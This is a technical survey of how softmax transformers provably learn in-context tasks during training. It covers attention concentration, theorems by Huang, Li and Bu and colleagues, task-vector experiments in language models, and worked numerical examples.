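# Provable task-vector formation in the training of nonlinear and softmax transformers

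## In-context learning, softmax attention and task vectors

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to solve a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, given the text "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a large language model continues with "Yellow". Each worked example, an input word with its label, is a *demonstration*. The last input, whose label the model has to supply, is the *query*. The prompt never names the task. Experiments since 2023 suggest that in many such cases the model condenses the demonstrations into one internal vector that represents the task, called a *task vector*. For some factual questions, the model then does little more than add vectors. For example, the vector for "capital of" plus the vector for "China" is close to the vector for "Beijing".

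A few mathematical papers try to derive this kind of behaviour from the training process. The networks they study are much smaller than a language model, with one attention layer, and are trained on artificial data, but the theorems describe how the weights change from the start of training to a solution.

### One attention layer

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, cuts text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with its *embedding*, a vector of d numbers. Large models learn their embeddings during training, but the proofs fix them beforehand and rely heavily on their geometry, in which unrelated ideas have perpendicular vectors.

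An attention layer moves information between tokens. It has three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. Write x_q for the embedding of the query and x_1, …, x_n for the tokens before it. The layer multiplies x_q by W_Q to get a query vector, and multiplies each earlier x_i by W_K to get a key and by W_V to get a value. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, describes the query vector as a request, the key as an address and the value as the stored content. The dot product of key and query vector gives a score,

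s_i = (W_K x_i) · (W_Q x_q),

the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1,

α_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n)),

and the output is the weighted sum α_1 W_V x_1 + … + α_n W_V x_n. (Language models also divide each score by the square root of the key dimension. The proofs leave that out.)

This example uses three tokens with two-dimensional embeddings, the query x_q = (1, 0), and three choices of W_K. W_Q and W_V are the identity matrix I, so they change nothing. With W_K = I, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and dividing each exponential by that sum gives the weights.

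| Token | Embedding | Weight, W_K = 0 | Weight, W_K = I | Weight, W_K = 5I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x_1 | (2, 0) | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.993 |
| x_2 | (1, 1) | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.007 |
| x_3 | (0, 1) | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.00005 |
| Output | | (1, 0.667) | (1.575, 0.335) | (1.993, 0.007) |

With W_K = 0 the layer takes a plain average. As the key matrix grows, the output approaches x_1. This is called *attention concentration*, meaning that nearly all the softmax weight falls on one identifiable group of tokens. Concentration is never total, because finite scores leave every token some weight. If one token's score exceeds each of the n − 1 others by at least g, the others together receive at most (n − 1)·exp(−g) of the weight, so a margin of ln(n/ε) is enough to push their share below ε. The weights sum to 1, so raising one token's weight lowers the total weight on the others. This coupling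 makes softmax hard to analyse, and much of the earlier theory avoided it by studying *linear attention*, which uses the raw scores s_i as weights.

The output then passes through further steps, and the proofs differ over which ones they include. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, apply layer normalisation, which in their model just rescales a vector to length 1, LN(z) = z/‖z‖. They then add the query's own embedding back in:

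h = LN(attention output) + x_q.

For the middle column of the table, (1.575, 0.335) has length 1.610. Normalising it gives (0.978, 0.208), and adding x_q gives h = (1.978, 0.208). The model outputs the token vector in its dictionary that has the largest dot product with h. The *residual stream* is the path that carries x_q around the attention layer and adds it to the output. In a full-size model every layer adds its update to this stream, so the last vector is the original embedding plus the updates from all the layers.

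Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?*, use a model with no residual stream. A ReLU layer multiplies the attention output by a matrix W_O, sets negative coordinates to zero, and combines the rest into one number, F = a · ReLU(W_O · attention output). The sign of F is the predicted label, +1 or −1. The attention sum runs over the demonstrations alone, so the query affects F only through the softmax weights. Nothing is added to the query in such a network, which limits what a theorem about it can establish about vector arithmetic.

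### What a theorem about training proves

Training starts from some initial weights θ_0 and a *loss* L(θ), a number that measures how badly the model with weights θ predicts the training labels. Gradient descent repeats one update,

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇L(θ_t),

where ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. On a bowl-shaped (convex) loss this leads to the minimum. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex, and as Zhao points out, a gradient near zero then need not mean that the weights are anywhere near the best ones.

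The usual loss for language models is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Users notice whether the top-ranked answer is right, and the *0-1 error*, a cruder measure, is the probability that it is wrong. The two measures can disagree on a single prompt. A model that gives the correct word probability 0.45 and a rival 0.50 has cross-entropy 0.80 and is wrong. A model that gives the correct word 0.40 and two rivals 0.30 each is right, despite its higher cross-entropy of 0.92. Bu and colleagues train on cross-entropy but prove their guarantee for 0-1 error, so their argument has to connect the two.

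A *training dynamics* theorem follows the updates from a stated starting point and bounds the number of steps until the model reaches a stated solution. Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, prove a clean one for softmax attention. Their inputs come from K mutually perpendicular unit vectors v_1, …, v_K, all about equally common. The label of an input is its dot product with a hidden vector w, which changes from prompt to prompt. One matrix, standing in for the product of the query and key matrices, is the only thing that training changes, and it starts at zero, so every demonstration begins with the same weight. If the prompt is long enough compared with K, and the target accuracy ε is not too small for the given K, gradient descent brings the loss within ε of its minimum in at most a constant times

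log(K)·K²/η + K·log(K/√ε)/(ε·η)

steps. The theorem also describes the trained layer. When the query is v_k, the demonstrations whose input is v_k hold all of the attention weight except a share of order √ε, for all but an exponentially small fraction of prompts. For the study of mechanisms this description is worth more than the loss bound, because a low loss by itself is compatible with many ways of getting there.

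These bounds use order notation. O(g) means at most a constant times g, Ω(g) means at least a constant times g, and Θ(g) means both. The term o(1) means a quantity that shrinks to zero as the problem grows. An error rate of Θ(1) therefore stays above some positive constant as the problem grows.

Much of the best-known theory of in-context learning proves something weaker, that suitable weights exist. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) contains a typical theorem: there are transformer weights for which the network, given a labelled example from a linear regression problem and a query, outputs the prediction for the query that one step of gradient descent on that single example would give. Zhao works through the version that uses all n demonstrations at once. Starting from w = 0, one step on the squared loss produces w = (η/n) Σ y_i x_i, and the prediction for the query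 is

x_q · w = (η/n) Σ y_i (x_i · x_q).

This is already linear attention, with scores x_i · x_q and values y_i, and *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gives explicit weight matrices that implement it. In these constructions, "gradient descent" means a calculation that a network with fixed weights carries out on its prompt. The theorem does not cover how training would produce those weights. Zhao describes theorems on what transformers can represent as "a possibility result, not a training guarantee". The 2022 paper also reports experiments in which small trained transformers either converged to the construction or behaved much like it.

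Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, study critical points of linear attention, which are weight settings where the gradient of the loss vanishes. Within a restricted family of weights, they find critical points at which the layer forms weighted sums of the demonstrations that can serve as task vectors. They take this as strong evidence that task vectors emerge from optimisation. The result does show that gradient descent would stay at such a point if it reached one. But the loss can have many critical points, and the theorem does not establish which one gradient descent reaches from ordinary initial weights.

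The gap between existence and training matters in practice because a network may be able to represent a good solution that training on the wrong data never finds. Bu and colleagues prove a case of this for one architecture with two kinds of training data. Proofs about training are also much scarcer than existence proofs, though their number is growing. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) calls the theory of transformer training dynamics largely open, although a universality theorem already covers what transformers can express. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) cites, among others, a proof that gradient descent on a multi-head softmax transformer converges to a form of ridge regression.

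### Task vectors

Three groups introduced the idea within a few months of each other in 2023, using different procedures. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning has two stages. Some of the layers compress the set of demonstrations S into a vector θ(S), and the remaining layers apply the rule that θ(S) encodes to the query x. This is hard to test because a transformer has access to S and x at every layer, so θ might depend on the query, and the later layers might use the demonstrations directly. To prevent θ from depending on the query, they ran the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query ("Plum") and stored the activation at the final arrow, at an intermediate layer. To prevent the later layers from using the demonstrations, they then ran the model on a new query without demonstrations and replaced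 the activation at the same place with the stored one. The model still performed the task with about 80 to 90 per cent of its normal accuracy.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built the vector from the outputs of individual attention *heads*. Each attention layer in a large model has several heads, which are copies of the attention operation with their own matrices. To find which heads carry the task, they gave the model prompts with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. They then summed the average outputs of the most effective heads to get a *function vector*, which they added to the activations in a new context.

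The arithmetic comes from *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). When the language model GPT2-Medium answers that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, its residual stream first represents "Poland", then one feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer that processes each token separately) adds a vector that changes it to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector where the stream represents "China" makes "Beijing" a more likely output.

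A task vector is an internal activation that the model computes from the demonstrations, that represents the task, and that can be reused for other queries. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) adds a test for whether one has formed. When the vector is inserted and the prompt has no demonstrations, the model should do nearly as well as it does with demonstrations, and better than it does with neither the vector nor demonstrations. Separating this concept into three properties helps in judging a theorem.

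1. The model computes the vector from the demonstrations, so demonstrations of another task yield another vector.
2. The vector works with queries from outside the prompt that produced it.
3. The vector acts by addition: task vector plus query representation gives, approximately, the representation of the answer.

One of these properties can hold without the others. The overwriting experiment of Hendel and colleagues is good evidence that the vector depends on the demonstrations and can be reused, but it is no evidence for addition, because the vector replaces an activation instead of being added to it. Todd and colleagues do add their vector, but its effect drops sharply if they add it in a late layer. They infer that the vector triggers further nonlinear computation instead of completing the answer by itself. Merullo and colleagues have the clearest case of addition, but they took their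 vector from a prompt that already contained a query. They showed only afterwards, by moving the vector elsewhere, that it did not depend on that query.

The term "task vector" has another meaning in model editing. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. The task vector of in-context learning is an activation that arises while the model processes a prompt, without any change to the weights.

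Hendel and colleagues acknowledged that they could not explain how the transformer forms or uses its task vector. Two years later, Bu and colleagues wrote that no study had explained why training by gradient methods leads to the addition. It is not obvious why gradient descent should produce a reusable vector for the task, because the training loss depends only on the final prediction. On suitable data, a network could also reduce the loss without representing the task, either by copying the label of the demonstration nearest the query or by memorising features of particular words.

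## Attention that selects the demonstrations resembling the query

In the first proofs about softmax attention, gradient descent learns to copy the label of a matching demonstration. Huang and colleagues work with data that suit this solution, since every input is one of only K perpendicular vectors v_1, …, v_K, here called *features*. The value matrix stays fixed during training and passes on only the labels, so the prediction is a weighted average of the labels in the prompt:

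ŷ = Attn_1 (w · v_1) + … + Attn_K (w · v_K),

where w is the prompt's hidden vector and Attn_k is the total attention weight on the demonstrations whose input is v_k. If the query is v_k, the correct answer is w · v_k. The layer can produce it without working out anything about w, by putting all its weight on the demonstrations that contain v_k.

The loss favours this directly. With query v_k, the prediction misses the target by the dot product of w with the vector v_k − Σ_m Attn_m v_m. The coordinates of w have mean zero, variance 1 and no correlation with one another, so averaging the squared error over w leaves the squared length of that vector:

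(1 − Attn_k)² + Σ_{m≠k} Attn_m².

This is zero only when Attn_k = 1.

The formula also shows that the trained layer fails when no demonstration contains v_k. Attn_k is then 0, the other weights still add up to 1, and the expression is at least 1 + 1/(K − 1), slightly worse than the error of 1 from always answering 0. Training cannot remove this error, and Huang and colleagues use it as the floor when measuring convergence. The floor is very low because the proof assumes prompts with many more than K³ demonstrations (well over a thousand for ten features), which almost certainly contain every feature.

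The data partly determine the outcome before training. The labels of different features are uncorrelated, so demonstrations of other features contain nothing that a weighted average could use, and the best available strategy is to look up the demonstrations that match the query. The theorem shows that gradient descent finds this strategy from zero weights, and how it does so.

### The phases of training

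Let A_k be the score of a matching demonstration when the query is v_k, and B_{k,n} the score of a demonstration with another feature v_n. Both start at zero. One step of gradient descent raises A_k by

η · E[ 1{query = v_k} · Attn_k · ((1 − Attn_k)² + Σ_{m≠k} Attn_m²) ],

where E is the average over prompts and 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. No factor is negative, so the matching score never falls. The scores B_{k,n} can move either way, and the proof consists largely of comparing their speed with that of A_k.

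When all features are about equally common, the query is v_k in roughly one prompt in K, and Attn_k starts near 1/K. The matching score therefore grows by order η/K² per step, while the other scores change by only order η/K³. In the first phase, A_k grows to about log K, which raises the attention on matching demonstrations to a level that does not shrink as K grows. With 100 equally common features, that attention starts at 0.01, reaches 0.5 at a matching score of 4.6, and reaches 0.99 at a score of 9.2. In the second phase, the attention approaches 1 more and more slowly because the remaining error is a factor in the update.

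Huang and colleagues also treat imbalanced data, in which v_1 makes up a constant fraction of all inputs and every other feature has a frequency of order 1/K. For the query v_1, a constant share of the attention falls on demonstrations of v_1 from the start, so training goes straight to the convergence phase and takes order log(1/√ε)/(ηε) steps, regardless of the number of features. For a rare query v_k, most of the initial attention also falls on demonstrations of v_1, which hinders learning. The proof divides training for these rare queries into four phases.

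| Phase | Main change for a rare query v_k | Steps, up to a constant factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Score of v_1 demonstrations falls to about −0.49 log K | K^1.98 · log K / η |
| 2 | Matching score rises to 0.5 log K | K² · log K / η |
| 3 | Matching score rises to log K | K^1.5 · log K / η |
| 4 | Attention on matching demonstrations approaches 1 | K · log(K/√ε) / (εη) |

The switch near −0.5 log K follows from the update rule. The update that lowers the score of v_1 demonstrations is of order Attn_1²/K, and the update that raises the matching score is of order 1/K² while Attn_k is still near 1/K. The two are equal when Attn_1 has dropped to about K^(−1/2), which corresponds to a score of −0.5 log K. After that, raising the matching score reduces the error faster than lowering the v_1 score further. Predictions for rare queries eventually become as accurate as those for common ones,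 but they take longer to get there.

The trained layer works for any w, including vectors outside the training distribution, because it copies labels regardless of how w produced them.

### Inputs with an irrelevant part

In these data a matching demonstration has exactly the same input as the query. Li and colleagues loosen this and add a ReLU layer after the attention. Their inputs have two parts,

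x = μ_j + κ ν_k.

Here μ_j is one of M_1 *relevant patterns* and ν_k is one of M_2 irrelevant patterns. All the patterns are perpendicular to one another and have the same length β, and κ is a random number between −1/2 and 1/2. Two relevant patterns, μ_a and μ_b, define each task. Inputs containing μ_a get the label +1, inputs containing μ_b get −1, and all other inputs get a random label. Since the order of the pair matters, there are M_1(M_1 − 1) tasks.

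Each demonstration enters the network as one token (x_i, y_i), with the input x_i stacked on top of a label vector y_i that is q for +1 and −q for −1. The query token is (x_q, 0). In a training prompt, each of the two decisive patterns appears with probability α/2 per demonstration, and the other M_1 − 2 patterns share the remaining 1 − α. So α is the expected fraction of demonstrations that are informative, and about half of those match any given query. Training minimises the hinge loss, which is zero once the output F has the correct sign and a size of at least 1.

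Theorem 3.3 guarantees, with high probability, an expected loss of order ε over all the tasks, including those absent from training. This guarantee must apply only to queries with a decisive pattern, since no model can predict a random label. The conditions are as follows, up to constant factors.

| Quantity | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Neurons in the ReLU layer | at least M_1² · log M_1 |
| Prompts per training step (batch size) | more than max(1/ε², M_1) · log M_1 |
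| Demonstrations per training prompt | at least max(log M_1/α, 1/(β²α)) |
| Demonstrations per test prompt | at least 1/α′ |
| Training steps | M_1 · √(log M_1) / (η · α^(2/3) · β^(2/3)) |

A batch size of order M_1 · log M_1 ensures that every relevant pattern appears often enough in each batch, and one of order log M_1/ε² averages out random variation in the gradient to within a relative error of ε.

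Prompt length matters because the layer needs a demonstration that matches the query. With 20 demonstrations and α = 0.8, the chance that none matches is 0.6^20, or about 0.00004. At α = 0.2 it is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. Keeping such failures rare across all patterns requires training prompts of length on the order of log M_1/α. However, the proof of a lemma on the growth of the query and key matrices assumes much longer training prompts, of order max(M_1, M_2) · log M_1, so the written argument does not fully support the shorter length in the theorem. For test prompts, the theorem assumes that a fraction of at least α′/2 of the demonstrations shares the query's pattern, which guarantees a match.

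The number of steps scales as α^(−2/3) because several weight matrices grow together. After T steps, the useful weights in the ReLU layer are of order αηT. The value matrix accumulates these weights and grows like α(ηT)². The output scales with the product of the two, α²(ηT)³, and reaches the required size of 1 when ηT is proportional to α^(−2/3). Cutting α from 0.8 to 0.2 therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 2.5.

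### Why M_1 tasks are enough

Training does not need to cover all M_1(M_1 − 1) tasks. The condition is that the training tasks map each relevant pattern to +1 and to −1 equally often, and at least once each. A ring of M_1 tasks does this: task 1 maps μ_1 to +1 and μ_2 to −1, task 2 maps μ_2 to +1 and μ_3 to −1, and so on, until the last task maps μ_{M_1} to +1 and μ_1 to −1. The ring is a fraction 1/(M_1 − 1) of all the tasks. (The paper prints this fraction as (M_1 − 1)^(−1/2), which does not agree with its own count.)

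Because of the equal split, the pattern alone does not predict the label, so the network can lower its loss only by using the labels in the prompt. If μ_1 always had the label +1 in training, the network could learn to output +1 whenever μ_1 appeared and ignore the demonstrations.

The network can then generalise to an unseen task, whose two patterns never occurred together in training, because what it has learned does not depend on pairs. The query and key matrices learn to match μ_1 with μ_1, μ_2 with μ_2 and so on, and the ReLU layer learns to distinguish q from −q, a distinction that is the same in every task. A new task uses two of the matches already learned in training.

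### How the trained network answers

The query and key matrices begin as small multiples of the identity on the input part of the token, so a demonstration that shares the query's pattern starts with a slightly higher score. Training enlarges this advantage. By Proposition 4.1, the trained matrices amplify the component of each token along its own relevant pattern to at least order √(log M_1). Components along other relevant patterns and irrelevant patterns stay smaller by a factor of order 1/M_1 + 1/M_2. Each score is the product of a key vector and a query vector, so matching demonstrations score on the order of log M_1 and the others score near zero.

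Because of that gap, the softmax function concentrates attention on the matching demonstrations. If their scores exceed the rest by g, the non-matching demonstrations together receive at most about ((2 − α)/α) · exp(−g) of the attention, where (2 − α)/α is the expected ratio of non-matching to matching demonstrations. When g is C · log M_1, the exponential is M_1^(−C). Corollary 4.3 accordingly gives a lower bound of 1 − Θ(1/M_1^C) on the attention to matching demonstrations, for a constant C above 1.

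All this growth depends on the ReLU layer, which blocks the gradient wherever its output is zero. Li and colleagues therefore track what they call lucky neurons, whose random starting weights happen to respond positively to both the input part and the label part of the attention output. A constant fraction of neurons are lucky, and the proof shows that they stay active for the relevant queries throughout training. The attention scores grow faster when these neurons respond more strongly and when more attention is still on the wrong demonstrations. As that misplaced attention shrinks, the scores grow more slowly, much as in the analysis by Huang and colleagues.

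Proposition 4.5 describes what the neurons learn. Each neuron's weights, combined with the value matrix, have an input part and a label part. The input part points almost exactly along the average of all the relevant patterns, so it responds nearly equally to each, and only the label part can decide the answer. The label part points along q if the neuron adds to F, and along −q if it subtracts from F.

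### A prompt with four demonstrations

In this example, the patterns and a label vector q have length 1, and the task maps μ_1 to +1 and μ_2 to −1. The prompt has one demonstration of μ_1, two of μ_2, and one of μ_3, whose label, −1, is chosen at random. The first query is μ_1 + 0.4ν_2. Before training, both matrices are 0.2 times the identity, so the scores are 0.04 times the dot products of the inputs. The trained layer is represented by assuming that each matrix doubles the relevant patterns and removes everything else. Matching demonstrations then score 4 and all others score 0. The last column uses the same demonstrations with the query μ_2 + 0.3ν_4.

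| Demonstration | Label | Weight before training, query with μ_1 | Weight after training, query with μ_1 | Weight after training, query with μ_2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| μ_1 − 0.3ν_1 | +1 | 0.257 | 0.948 | 0.009 |
| μ_2 + 0.4ν_2 | −1 | 0.249 | 0.017 | 0.491 |
| μ_2 − 0.1ν_3 | −1 | 0.247 | 0.017 | 0.491 |
| μ_3 + 0.2ν_1 | −1 | 0.247 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| Label part of the weighted sum | | −0.486q | 0.896q | −0.982q |

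Before training, the layer roughly averages the demonstrations, so the three negative labels outweigh the label of the one relevant demonstration. The second demonstration even gets slightly more weight because it shares the irrelevant pattern ν_2 with the query. After training, the label part is 0.896q. Neurons aligned with q respond with 0.896 plus an offset from the relevant pattern. Neurons aligned with −q receive −0.896 plus the same offset, and the ReLU function sets this sum to zero if it is negative. The first group's response is larger whatever the offset, so F is positive and the answer is +1.

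Li and colleagues describe the weighted sum in such a case as close to (μ_1, q). This is slightly inaccurate for a prompt with a single match. The sum here also contains −0.281ν_1, because attention can select a demonstration but cannot separate its relevant part from its irrelevant part. The ReLU layer removes this extra term because the input part of its weights is nearly perpendicular to every irrelevant pattern.

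### Experiments and pruning

The experiments use synthetic data of the same kind, with 24 irrelevant patterns and 6 relevant ones, which give 30 tasks. Li and colleagues trained the one-layer network on 6 tasks, using prompts of 20 demonstrations, and tested it on the other 24. As predicted, attention concentrated on matching demonstrations, and the large neurons turned towards the expected directions. The number of training steps needed scaled as α^(−2/3), and the prompt length needed scaled as 1/α. Error on new tasks was substantial with fewer than M_1 training tasks, and about zero with M_1 or more that met the labelling condition. These results support the theorem well, but the data were built to satisfy its assumptions. Li and colleagues also trained a small version of GPT-2 with three layers and two heads, which again needed longer prompts when a smaller fraction of the demonstrations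 was informative.

Li and colleagues compared the transformer with standard classifiers that used the demonstrations as training data. These included logistic regression, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the label of the closest example or the majority label of the closest three. The transformer had no significant advantage when 80 per cent of the demonstrations were informative, but it needed the fewest demonstrations when only 60 per cent were. The trained layer resembles a nearest-neighbour method that has learned beforehand which components of the input to compare.

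The pruning theorem bounds the error from removing neurons after training. A constant fraction of the neurons has weights of constant size, and the rest have weights of at most order 1/√M_2. Removing all the small neurons leaves an error of order ε + M_1^(−1/2). Removing a fraction R of the large ones causes an error of at least order R. In the experiment, about 15 per cent of the neurons were small, and pruning up to roughly that share did no harm.

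### Looking up an example and representing a task

Both networks learn new tasks from their prompts, and both proofs identify the internal quantity that makes this possible. This quantity is a single label value in Huang and colleagues' proof and the attention-weighted sum in Li and colleagues' proof. The sum is a vector, so it can be checked against the three properties of a task vector, which depends on the demonstrations, can be reused with other queries, and acts by addition.

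The sum depends on the demonstrations. If the task maps μ_1 to −1 instead of +1, the sum for a query with μ_1 changes from about (μ_1, q) to about (μ_1, −q).

A vector stored from one query cannot be reused for the other kind of query, even though the task is the same. In the worked example, the same four demonstrations produce roughly (μ_1, q) for one query and (μ_2, −q) for the other. If an experimenter stores the first vector and inserts it while the network processes a query with μ_2, it replaces the only part of the calculation that depends on the query, so the network answers +1 when the correct answer is −1. Over an even mix of the two kinds of query, the stored vector would be right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

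A neutral query, like the dummy word that Hendel and colleagues used, does not help either. The counterpart here is an input with no relevant pattern, which gives every demonstration about the same score. If the prompt has equal numbers of demonstrations with μ_1 and μ_2, the sum is then

½(μ_1, q) + ½(μ_2, −q) = (½(μ_1 + μ_2), 0).

The reversed task, with μ_1 labelled −1 and μ_2 labelled +1, gives the same vector. The average shows which patterns occurred but not which label goes with which pattern. Each task does have a reusable vector. For the original task, one such vector is μ_1 − μ_2, whose dot product with any decisive query has the sign of the correct label. But to build it, the network would have to multiply each input by its label before summing, and the value matrix, which acts on the stacked token, cannot do that.

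Addition fails too, because the network has no residual stream. The label also occupies coordinates of its own, separate from the input.

The strongest argument for calling the sum a task vector depends on defining the task narrowly, as "label the inputs that contain μ_1". The vector (μ_1, q) does represent that task, because the network computes it from the demonstrations, it works for every query with μ_1 whatever the query's irrelevant part, and the ReLU layer can answer from it alone. Two such vectors, one for μ_1 and one for μ_2, would specify the full task, but the network never holds both at once. It has to use the demonstrations again for each new query, whereas the experiment that established task vectors in language models was designed to show that the model could do without them.

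In extending the theorem, Li and colleagues argue that the mechanism still works when several relevant patterns have the label +1 and several others −1, provided that some demonstration shares the query's pattern. This condition also suggests that the mechanism does not represent the whole rule, because a model that did would not need a matching demonstration. In *In-Context Learning with Representations*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) study generalisation to inputs that the prompt does not contain. For nonlinear regression tasks, they find that training can achieve this when the transformer learns the function behind the labels.

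A layer with softmax attention can still represent a task. Le, Lok and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context* for a very simple family of tasks. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, with label 1 if it is at or below a hidden threshold and 0 otherwise. There is no query. Each demonstration gets the score λy_i + ωx_i, where λ and ω are the only trainable parameters, and the output is the average of the inputs, weighted by the softmax of their scores. For example, if 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 have label 1, 0.7 and 0.9 have label 0, λ = 45 and ω = 50, then 0.6 gets the highest score because it is the largest input with label 1. The output is 0.599, a good estimate of the threshold, which must lie between 0.6 and 0.7.

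When ω starts fairly large, gradient descent first balances λ and ω and then increases both without limit, so attention concentrates increasingly on that one demonstration. With m training tasks of n demonstrations each, and a new prompt of N demonstrations, Le and colleagues bound the error by a term of order 1/min(m, n) + 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. Any number of new queries can then be classified by comparing them with the output, and the probability of misclassifying a random query equals the error in the threshold.

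This output depends on the demonstrations and is reusable, although it acts by comparison rather than addition. Attention also concentrates here, but it selects the demonstration nearest the task's boundary, whatever the query. The training makes this easier than it would be for a language model, because the loss compares the output directly with the true threshold. The networks of Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues are trained only on the correct answer for one query at a time.

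Whether a layer learns to look up matches also depends heavily on the type of data. Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues use a finite set of recurring patterns, so a long enough prompt contains a match for nearly every query. Other work on in-context learning uses tasks where single matches are less useful. Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues (2026), in *In-context classification*, analyse linear attention on prompts whose labels depend, with some randomness, on a hidden direction that the model must infer from all the demonstrations together. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that a softmax layer can come close to a linear one on long prompts, so results about linear attention can carry over. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, find that several softmax heads trained together on linear regression develop diagonal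 key-query matrices, so the scores still measure similarity to the query. Nearly all of these results are for one layer. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) identifies only two earlier studies of softmax training with several layers, and both train the layers one at a time.

In Li and colleagues' data, two demonstrations of the same task with opposite labels have nothing in common, and this is the feature of the data that matters most for vector arithmetic. Their relevant patterns are perpendicular and their label vectors cancel, so averaging them destroys the information about the task. If every demonstration instead contained the same component identifying the task, averaging would preserve that component and cancel out the differences between individual words.

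## Task concepts as directions: the data model behind vector arithmetic

In the data of Bu and colleagues, all the words and labels of a task have a component in common. Each task k, such as "capital of", has a direction a_k in embedding space, its *task concept*. Another direction b_k, the *low-level feature*, tells the items within the task apart by its sign. K tasks have 2K such directions, all of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another. In the simplest case, an input word x and its label y are

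x = 0.1 a_k ± b_k and y = a_k ± b_k,

with the same sign in both. If China has the plus sign and Japan the minus sign, then Beijing is a_k + b_k and Tokyo is a_k − b_k. The plain average of the four tokens in "China → Beijing, Japan → Tokyo" is 0.55 a_k, because the low-level features cancel.

Since a task has only one low-level feature, with two signs, it has only two correct answers. "Capital of" would cover two countries.

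### Words with several meanings

Most words belong to more than one task, so the full definition adds further concepts and some noise:

x = Σ_j (0.1 a_j ± b_j) + ξ.

The sum always includes the prompt's own task. It includes each of the other K − 1 tasks with probability 1/K and a random sign, so a word has just under one extra meaning on average. The noise ξ is Gaussian. In the simulations, which use 3,000 dimensions, its length is about 0.55, but its dot product with any single direction is typically about 0.01. Labels in the demonstrations have the same form, with a_j in place of 0.1 a_j. The correct answer to the query is always the clean vector a_k ± b_k for the prompt's task.

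Bu and colleagues give the example prompt "Japan → Sakura, China →". Sakura, the cherry blossom, is both a national symbol and a national flower, so the answer could be Panda (national symbol) or Peony (national flower). Further demonstrations resolve the ambiguity because each must contain the *shared task concept*, the one common to all demonstrations and the query, while other concepts appear only by chance.

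The subscripts S and F denote the symbol task and the flower task. The embedding of China is 0.1 a_S + b_S + 0.1 a_F + b_F, Panda is a_S + b_S, and Peony is a_F + b_F. The table shows the scores of three candidate answers after adding a task vector of length 1 to the embedding of China. Each score is the dot product of this sum with the candidate's embedding, which is scaled to length 1 as in the paper.

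| Candidate answer | Task vector a_S | Task vector a_F | Equal mix of a_S and a_F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda | 1.485 | 0.778 | 1.278 |
| Peony | 0.778 | 1.485 | 1.278 |
| China, with its symbol meaning only | 1.104 | 1.005 | 1.075 |

So the same query gives either answer, depending on the vector that the network retrieves from the demonstrations.

### Three kinds of prompt

Bu and colleagues define three data distributions. *Demonstration prompts* have the usual in-context learning format and never name the task. *Question-answer sentences* represent text such as "What is the capital of Japan? Tokyo". In these, M tokens precede the query word. One, at a random position, is the task concept a_k plus noise, and the others are filler tokens, whose vectors are perpendicular to all the concepts. The third distribution combines the two formats by using complete question-answer sentences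 as demonstrations.

| Data | What the network sees | Where a_k occurs | Where ±b_k occurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration prompts | J word-label pairs, then a query word | Every label, and weakly in every word | Demonstrations and query |
| Question-answer sentences | M − 1 filler tokens and one task token, then a query word | The task token, and weakly in the query word | Query only |
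| Prompts made of question-answer sentences | J sentences with answers, then a question | Task tokens and labels, and weakly in every word | Demonstrations and query |

In the main theorem, a network trained only on question-answer sentences retrieves a_k from demonstration prompts. Training on the other two kinds of data does not have this effect.

### Are concepts perpendicular in language models?

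Two lines of work on trained models support the perpendicular directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives them from next-word prediction. In the paper's model, each token stands for one setting of m yes-or-no concepts, and a context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. After a context d, the probability of a token c is proportional to exp(f(d) · g(c)), where f(d) and g(c) are learned vectors.

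Let Δ = g(king) − g(queen). The log-odds of "king" against "queen" are then f(d) · Δ. Suppose new information about an unrelated concept changes the context from d to d′ without changing these odds. Then f(d′) · Δ = f(d) · Δ, so Δ is perpendicular to f(d′) − f(d), the direction in which the unrelated concept moves the context vector. If each concept has the same direction among token vectors as among context vectors, the token directions of the two concepts are also perpendicular. Jiang and colleagues prove, for a simplified part of the training problem, that gradient descent makes the token and context directions match.

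In the language model LLaMA-2, they found that token differences for one concept, such as the change from a verb to its past tense, point in partly similar directions, and that the directions for different concepts are almost perpendicular. However, the theorem requires a separate token for every combination of concept values, and no vocabulary comes close to that. In their simulations, nearly perpendicular directions appeared even for concepts that depended on each other, provided there were enough dimensions.

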